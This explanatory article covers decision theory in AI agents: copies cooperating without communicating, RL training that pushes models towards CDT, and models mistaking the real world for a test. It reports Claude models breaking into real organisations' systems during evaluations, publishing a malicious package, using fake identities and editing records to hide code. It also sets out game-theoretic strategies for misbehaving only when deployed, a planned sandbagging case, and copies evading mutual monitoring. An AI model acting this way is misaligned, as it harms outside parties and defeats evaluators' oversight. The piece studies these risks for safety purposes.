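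Kundu and colleagues also describe this reasoning as a new kind of equilibrium. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the new equilibrium, a player who considers changing expects each of the other players to make the same change with probability b. With the payoffs above, mutual defection is stable if b is below 1/2, and mutual cooperation is stable if b is above 1/2. Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups. With ten players and a b of 0.9, there is only a 39% chance that all nine others would change too. In the experiments, models also cooperated less when they faced more than one other player.

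Kindness does not seem to explain the cooperation. According to another model's classification of their written reasoning, players nearly always considered their own payoff and rarely the total for everyone. As similarity rose, they relied more on the argument that players who think alike will choose alike, which appeared in up to 96% of the reasoning.

The models were less sensitive to where the similarity score came from. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise, and Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. An outsider could exploit this by giving an agent a false score. Some models also cooperated much less when the researchers described the same information as a measure of difference. That change of wording would not affect an agent that consistently applied EDT.

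Anthropic says developers should care about these tendencies because models that favour EDT may be better at cooperating with their copies without communicating. That would make it harder to use them to monitor one another, as in the auditing example. But the same tendency might help such models cooperate with other agents in ways that people want.

### How training can favour CDT

Developers can change a model's decision rule without meaning to. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Suppose a program learns Newcomb's problem this way, playing against a predictor who knows how often it takes one box but not what it will do in a particular round. The opaque box is then equally likely to be full whatever the program does in that round, so taking both boxes scores $1,000 more on average. Training therefore favours two-boxing,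 the predictor fills the box less and less often, and the program ends up with $1,000 a round.

James Bell, Linda Linsefors and colleagues studied the general case in 2021. They proved that if a learner that estimates the value of each action settles on a policy, every action the policy takes must be the best one available while that policy is held fixed. In some problems of this kind, such a learner can't reach the best policy, and in others it may never settle on any policy.

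In 2026, researchers tested a similar effect on Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They wrote 32 prompts, each a prisoner's dilemma against another instance of the same model. In one, two market stalls each decide whether to hold or slash their prices. In others, the choice is hidden in an ordinary task, such as whether to mention a river in a haiku. At each training step, the model answered every prompt 16 times. The researchers scored each answer by its average result against the other 15, then reinforced or discouraged it according to how far its score was above or below the average of all 16.

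In half the prompts, cooperating costs one point and gives the other player two. If eight of the 16 answers cooperate, each cooperator meets seven cooperators and eight defectors, so it scores (7 − 8)/15, or about −0.07. Each defector meets eight cooperators and seven defectors, and scores 16/15, or about 1.07. The same sum for other groups gives:

| Cooperators out of 16 | Cooperator's score | Defector's score | Group average |
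|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | none | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 1.60 | 0.75 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 4 | −0.60 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 0 | none | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In every mixed group, a defector scores 1.13 more than a cooperator, so training makes defection more likely, even though the group's average falls as the number of cooperators falls. Comparing each answer with its own group doesn't reward the benefit of everyone cooperating, because that benefit raises the whole group's average. If the researchers had instead scored each answer against an exact duplicate of itself, cooperators would have received 1 and defectors 0, and training would have favoured cooperation.

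In the other 16 prompts, a player who defects against a cooperator gets ten points instead of two. With eight cooperators, a defector then scores about 5.33, so the incentive to defect is much stronger.

The training had converged after 70 steps, or nearly 36,000 answers. At the start, Kimi went back and forth about the market stalls before deciding to hold its price, because its copy would do the same. By the end, it reasoned that slashing the price was better whatever the copy did. It still noted that the other stall's owner was an identical model, but concluded from this only that both would slash their prices.

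The change carried over to abstract questions. In 1,000 samples, the trained model was 3.4 times as likely as the original to say that CDT is the correct decision theory. On DTBench's 130 attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two changed the other way. The net change of 22 answers is about 32% of the questions on which Kimi originally agreed only with EDT. When each model was asked 20 times whether it is irrational to cooperate with a copy in a prisoner's dilemma, the original never said yes and the trained model said yes 18 times.

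But the model's new view depended on context. When the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, the trained model answered no all 20 times, and its reasoning often concluded that cooperating is rational. So the training had made the model more likely to favour arguments for CDT, but it could still produce arguments against CDT.

The researchers stress that they showed only that the effect is possible. They chose a very simple set-up that would produce it with few resources, and they think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models on games that so directly resemble a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. In more general training with several agents, the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker and noisier, and training for the decision rule that developers want might easily override it. But commercial models may go through far more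 training of this general kind. The researchers have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in practice.

Released models have so far trended towards EDT or FDT instead, even though developers use a lot of reinforcement learning. Perhaps little of that training pits copies of a model against one another, or perhaps what the models learn from text outweighs it. Published tests don't show which explanation is right.

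The researchers also suggest ways to prevent the effect, such as teaching the model to choose whatever policy it would want every instance in its position to follow. In the two-point games, that policy is to always cooperate, so there are no defectors for training to reward. They note that this fails if defecting against a cooperator gives four points, because the best shared policy is then to cooperate only 75% of the time. The same calculation gives about 56% for their own ten-point games, so on those prompts some instances of a model that followed the policy would still defect, and training could reward them.

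They also suggest openly instructing the model to reason by CDT during these games, so that it learns to reason this way only when instructed. This could backfire if the instruction produces more CDT reasoning, training reinforces it, and the habit spreads to situations without the instruction.

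## Taking the real world for a test

Before developers release an AI model, they test it in simulated offices, websites and computer networks. A model can know a lot about how these tests work and still not know whether its current task is one. "Am I being tested?" is therefore a self-locating question, like Beauty's question about what day it is. Current models often answer it in their written reasoning, and the answer can affect what they do. In anthropic capture, an AI's doubt about whether its surroundings are real is meant to restrain it. But if the AI becomes sure that nothing around it is real, it can become reckless instead.

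### How sure an agent needs to be

Suppose an agent is considering a risky step that would help it finish its task. It wants to finish the task even in a test, but it thinks harm matters only if the harm is real. If its credence that this is a test is p, it takes the step when

p × gain > (1 − p) × harm.

With a gain of 1 and a harm of 100, p has to be above 100/101, or just over 99%.

An overconfident agent easily meets that high threshold. Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that it is in a test whenever its surroundings look a certain way, but it is right only 95% of the time. It expects to gain about 0.9 from each risky step (0.999 − 0.1), but it actually loses about 4 on average (0.95 − 5).

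An agent close to the threshold should want to find out more before it acts. If it is 99.5% sure that it is in a test, acting at once has an expected value of 0.995 − 0.5 = 0.495. If its operators could first tell it truthfully whether it is in a test, it could act only in tests, which would raise the expected value to 0.995. Their answer would therefore add 0.5, about as much as the expected value of acting at once.

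Even an agent with accurate beliefs can cause harm its designers would never accept. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 tasks that look alike are tests. An agent that knows this is 99.9% sure each time that it is in a test, so it always takes a step that would do harm if the task were real. Over 1,000 tasks, it gains 1 in each of the 999 tests and does harm of 100 in the one real task, which is a good result by its own goals. But its designers count only the harm, because they don't value success in a test for its own sake.

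### Four incidents at Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. In September it added a fourth incident, after a wider search of about 481 million transcripts that found no others as serious. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN and The Indian Express reported in August and September.

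In all four Claude incidents, the task was to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's network. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to it. The prompts did not specify which systems were off limits.

| Model | What it took the real systems for | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulated internet | It ran out of time |
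| Internal research model | A sealed copy of the internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | It used up its computing allowance |

So only two of the models mistook the real world for a simulation. The other two mostly assumed that anything they could reach was part of the exercise.

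In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Early on, it had remarked that a protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet", and that publishing the package there would be wrong. In its next step, it decided that the internet was probably simulated. It didn't recognise the genuine authorities that vouch for secure websites, and it thought the date on the systems, 2026, showed that they were staged. When security scanners installed the package, it took them for scripted actors.

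### Why Anthropic called this misaligned

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had arguably been reasonable to believe they were in a simulation. Exercises like these often include realistic details. But in September Anthropic concluded that the models had been misaligned, because their reasoning was biased and they pursued their task recklessly. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote.

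To test for bias, the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each output from the incident without its context. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only 1% of its actions. This gap alone doesn't prove bias, because the copies had not seen the instruction that there was no internet access. An agent that trusts such an instruction might reasonably start with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation. But if each new sign is three times as likely in the real world as in a simulation, seven independent signs make the real world more likely.

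The researchers paused the record at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had decided to publish the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. Within about 200 more actions, only about 15% did, although the evidence that the internet was real had kept growing. The model was also twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm (27% against 13%) when the researchers described its answer as a private note that its operators would not read.

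When the researchers asked the agent for the probability that its target was real, it said 5%. By the threshold rule, a risky step is then worthwhile only if the harm would be less than 19 times the gain. When they asked why it was going ahead, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less without any new evidence, which raises the limit to 49–99 times or more. It also argued that its next step was not the harmful one. Across all cases where the agent had admitted some risk and the researchers challenged it, 56% of the time it went back to saying it was certain that the situation was a test, and only 7% of the time did it stop or scale back its actions.

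The evidence of recklessness comes from replays in which the researchers edited what the model saw. When it saw stronger signs of a real internet just before committing to its plan, the share of replays in which it said that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Yet it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays either way. An agent weighing the chance of real harm should have become more cautious, unless it still considered that chance tiny. Only a flat statement that the system was live on the public internet always stopped the model from publishing the package as planned. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

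The model's tendency to continue what it was already doing seems to have mattered more than its beliefs. When the researchers reminded it which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays, but if it had taken three more turns since the reminder, it stopped in only 40%.

Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in any of the four incidents, and no sign that a model was pursuing a goal beyond its task. It is less clear whether Mythos 5 believed what it wrote. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words picked up a "this is real" signal in 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its surroundings simulated. But the output of these tools can be made up, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

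The internal research model took the question more seriously. After its assigned target shut down, it used about 50,000 tokens (short pieces of text) working out whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was not. Some of its evidence supported this, such as replies that seemed to arrive too quickly. But it judged only 31% of its evidence to be a sign of the real internet, while a separate copy that saw each piece alone judged 66% to be. When questioned, the model always admitted at least some bias.

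The model later recognised a real company and stopped, which Anthropic at first found encouraging. But when the researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It would probably have stopped within about 130 actions if every further ten had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping it, but it might never have stopped if the same reasoning carried over from one step to the next. It stopped much more reliably when the researchers told it that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. It then gave up every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

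### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

The finding of no concealment does not cover a separate case in the *Incident Report* from AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access during a cybersecurity test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

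AISI found mixed evidence about whether the agent thought it was in a test. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) notes that agents in this incident repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation and explained away evidence that the people were real. The editing doesn't settle the question, because an agent that took the maintainer for a scripted character would still have needed that character to approve the code.

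### A game of tests and deployment

The Claude models behaved badly because they believed too readily that they were in a test, or that everything they could reach was part of one. Evaluators usually worry about the reverse, an AI that behaves well only because it might be in a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) models this as a game. An evaluator tests an AI several times and deploys it only if it never misbehaves in the tests. The AI cares only about what happens in deployment. It cannot tell a test from deployment or remember earlier tests, so it has to misbehave with the same probability on every occasion. The absent-minded driver's problem has the same structure, because the driver has to follow the same policy at every exit.

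Suppose that in deployment the AI gets 1 for behaving well and 5 for behaving badly, and that it gets nothing if the evaluator rejects it. If it misbehaves with probability p and faces three tests, its average payoff is

(1 − p)³ × (1 + 4p).

The first part is the AI's chance of passing all three tests, and the second is its average payoff once deployed. Always behaving well gives exactly 1. Misbehaving 1/16 of the time gives 0.824 × 1.25, or about 1.03, which is the most the AI can get. With four tests, the best policy is never to misbehave. For a very small p, each test lowers the AI's chance of deployment by about p, while misbehaving in deployment raises its average payoff by 4p, so four tests are just enough to offset that gain.

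| Number of tests | How often the AI misbehaves under its best policy | Chance that the tests catch it | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | none | 5.00 |
| 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 1.56 |
| 2 | 16.7% | 30.6% | 1.16 |
| 3 | 6.25% | 17.6% | 1.03 |
| 4 or more | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

These figures agree with the general formula that Kovařík and colleagues give. They set the payoff for misbehaving to 1, so the payoff for behaving well becomes u = 1/5. With n tests, the best probability of misbehaving is

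p = 1 − (1 / (1 − u)) × n / (n + 1).

Three tests give 1 − 1.25 × 0.75 = 1/16, and four give 1 − 1.25 × 0.8 = 0. With more than four, the formula gives a negative number, so the AI's best policy is still never to misbehave.

The AI can reach the same threshold by estimating how likely it is that it is deployed. If there are four tests and it always behaves well, it goes through all four and one deployment, so on each occasion its credence that it is deployed should be 1/5. Misbehaving once gains it 4 if it is deployed and loses it 1 if it is in a test. The expected gain from misbehaving is therefore 4 × 1/5 − 1 × 4/5 = 0, which gives it no reason to misbehave. With three tests, its credence that it is deployed is 1/4 and the expected gain is 4 × 1/4 − 1 × 3/4 = 0.25, so it has a reason to misbehave.

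Tewolde and colleagues, whose 2026 benchmark includes problems of this kind, say that testing can both screen out misaligned agents and discipline the ones that get through. In this example, each test after the first improves discipline but makes screening worse. With four tests, a misaligned AI and a well-intentioned one both have a perfect record, so the evaluator learns nothing about which it has. The evaluator is safe only as long as the AI can't recognise deployment.

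Tests also deter misbehavior less if the evaluator sometimes skips one. In one of the benchmark's examples, the AI gets 10 for misbehaving and 1 for behaving well. The evaluator runs at most two tests, and before each one there is a 4/5 chance that it continues testing. The AI's best policy is to misbehave about 45% of the time, compared with about 26% if both tests always took place. In versions with several kinds of task, an agent might behave perfectly in one kind so that it can misbehave in another.

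Kovařík and colleagues use a larger example to show why a clean test record can mislead. A company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests and then uses it for 10,000 tasks. At first, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned and would rather write code with security flaws. If a misaligned assistant had a fixed 1% chance of inserting a flaw each time, passing every test would cut the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But suppose it can choose how often to insert flaws, and gets nothing from writing secure code in deployment. Its best policy is then to insert a flaw in about one in 1,000 tasks. This gives it a 37% chance of passing every test, and if it passes, it would insert about ten flaws in deployment. So even if the assistant passes every test, the company should still think there is about a 27% chance that it is misaligned.

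### When the agent can tell the difference

If the AI can always tell a test from deployment, it behaves well in every test, misbehaves in deployment and gets the full 5. More tests don't change this. Passing them shows that the AI can do good work but doesn't show that it will do so in deployment.

Occasional clues can be almost as damaging. Suppose the AI faces four tests and recognises deployment in one case out of five, but otherwise has no idea where it is. Its best policy is to misbehave only when it is certain that it is deployed. It then passes every test and averages 1.8 instead of 1, and it would do the same if there were 1,000 tests. But if the AI often recognises tests and rarely recognises deployment, the absence of a clue suggests deployment, so it may misbehave whenever it sees none. It can then misbehave in a test that it mistakes for deployment, so more tests can help to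 catch it.

In the game, the AI places no value on succeeding in a test for its own sake. That doesn't seem true of Mythos 5, which pursued the secret information while insisting that everything around it was simulated. Making tests more realistic restrains an agent that is waiting for deployment, but not one that discounts simulated harm and assumes that most situations are tests. The second kind of agent will at least reveal the problem in tests, before release.

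### What models say and what they do

Bad behaviour in a test is still hard to interpret, as Anthropic found when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as an actual simulation. The task could be solved only by going outside its stated limits, and an automated auditor tried to provoke misbehaviour. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

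In every harmful run, the model said that at least part of the situation was fake. In 76% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but claimed that the people it met were bots or actors. The newer models were less likely to conclude that they were in a simulation, and less likely to do serious harm when they did. But the test was in fact a simulation, so it can't show how they would behave if they mistook the real world for one.

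XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models do better because of better training or because they are more aware of being evaluated. If awareness is the cause, the improvement might disappear outside tests.

An early case shows that suspicion of being tested can improve a model's behaviour. Kovařík and colleagues describe a test in which Claude 3.7 read that a high score in biology would prevent its deployment. It planned to give some wrong answers, then suspected that the real test was whether it would do so, and answered correctly. Evaluators who looked only at the answers would have missed its plan to underperform. For similar reasons, AISI attaches caveats to a study that found no sabotage of research by three earlier Claude models. More sophisticated models might sabotage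 research only when confident of success, and AISI is still working on how to measure whether models are aware of being evaluated.

Models that suspect a test don't always behave well. In November 2026 Taraz and colleagues placed nine models in a simulated company, where they acted as personal assistants to employees who had private reasons for avoiding a colleague. The models often wrote that they might be in an evaluation, but many still misled the colleague. Among the assistants running open-weight models, 135 tried to avoid the colleague, and 107 of those gave false or misleading reasons. These totals don't show whether the assistants that suspected an evaluation behaved differently from the others.

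The way developers train models may make them more likely to suspect a test. Many training environments are simulations, and Anthropic thinks this may bias its models towards assuming they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model correctly judged that its surroundings were simulated and used this to excuse reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour. This behaviour became rarer as training went on, so Anthropic doesn't think that training was simply rewarding it. Anthropic has not found a single cause for the model's biased reasoning.

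Training can also reduce the bias. Anthropic took a partly trained version of Mythos 5 and gave it more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, including impossible ones that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had left early versions of such tasks out of the released model's training, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, but now considers that decision a mistake.

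### Asking about permission instead of reality

An agent could avoid the threshold calculation by giving simulated harm the same weight as real harm. Its credence that it was in a test would then not affect whether it took a harmful step. But it would also refuse legitimate security exercises, which require it to attack simulated systems. To take part in those safely, it needs to know what its operators have authorised.

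Opus 4.7's behaviour suggests that this can work. The model already knew that its target was a real company, so further evidence of that made almost no difference. It acted against the target in about 69% of unedited replays and 67% of replays with the extra evidence. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut this to about 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read and changed nothing. A direct message from the operator forbidding access cut it to zero. But the model questioned for itself who owned the system or whether it had authorisation in only 1.5% of replays, so its operators would have had to set the limits in advance.
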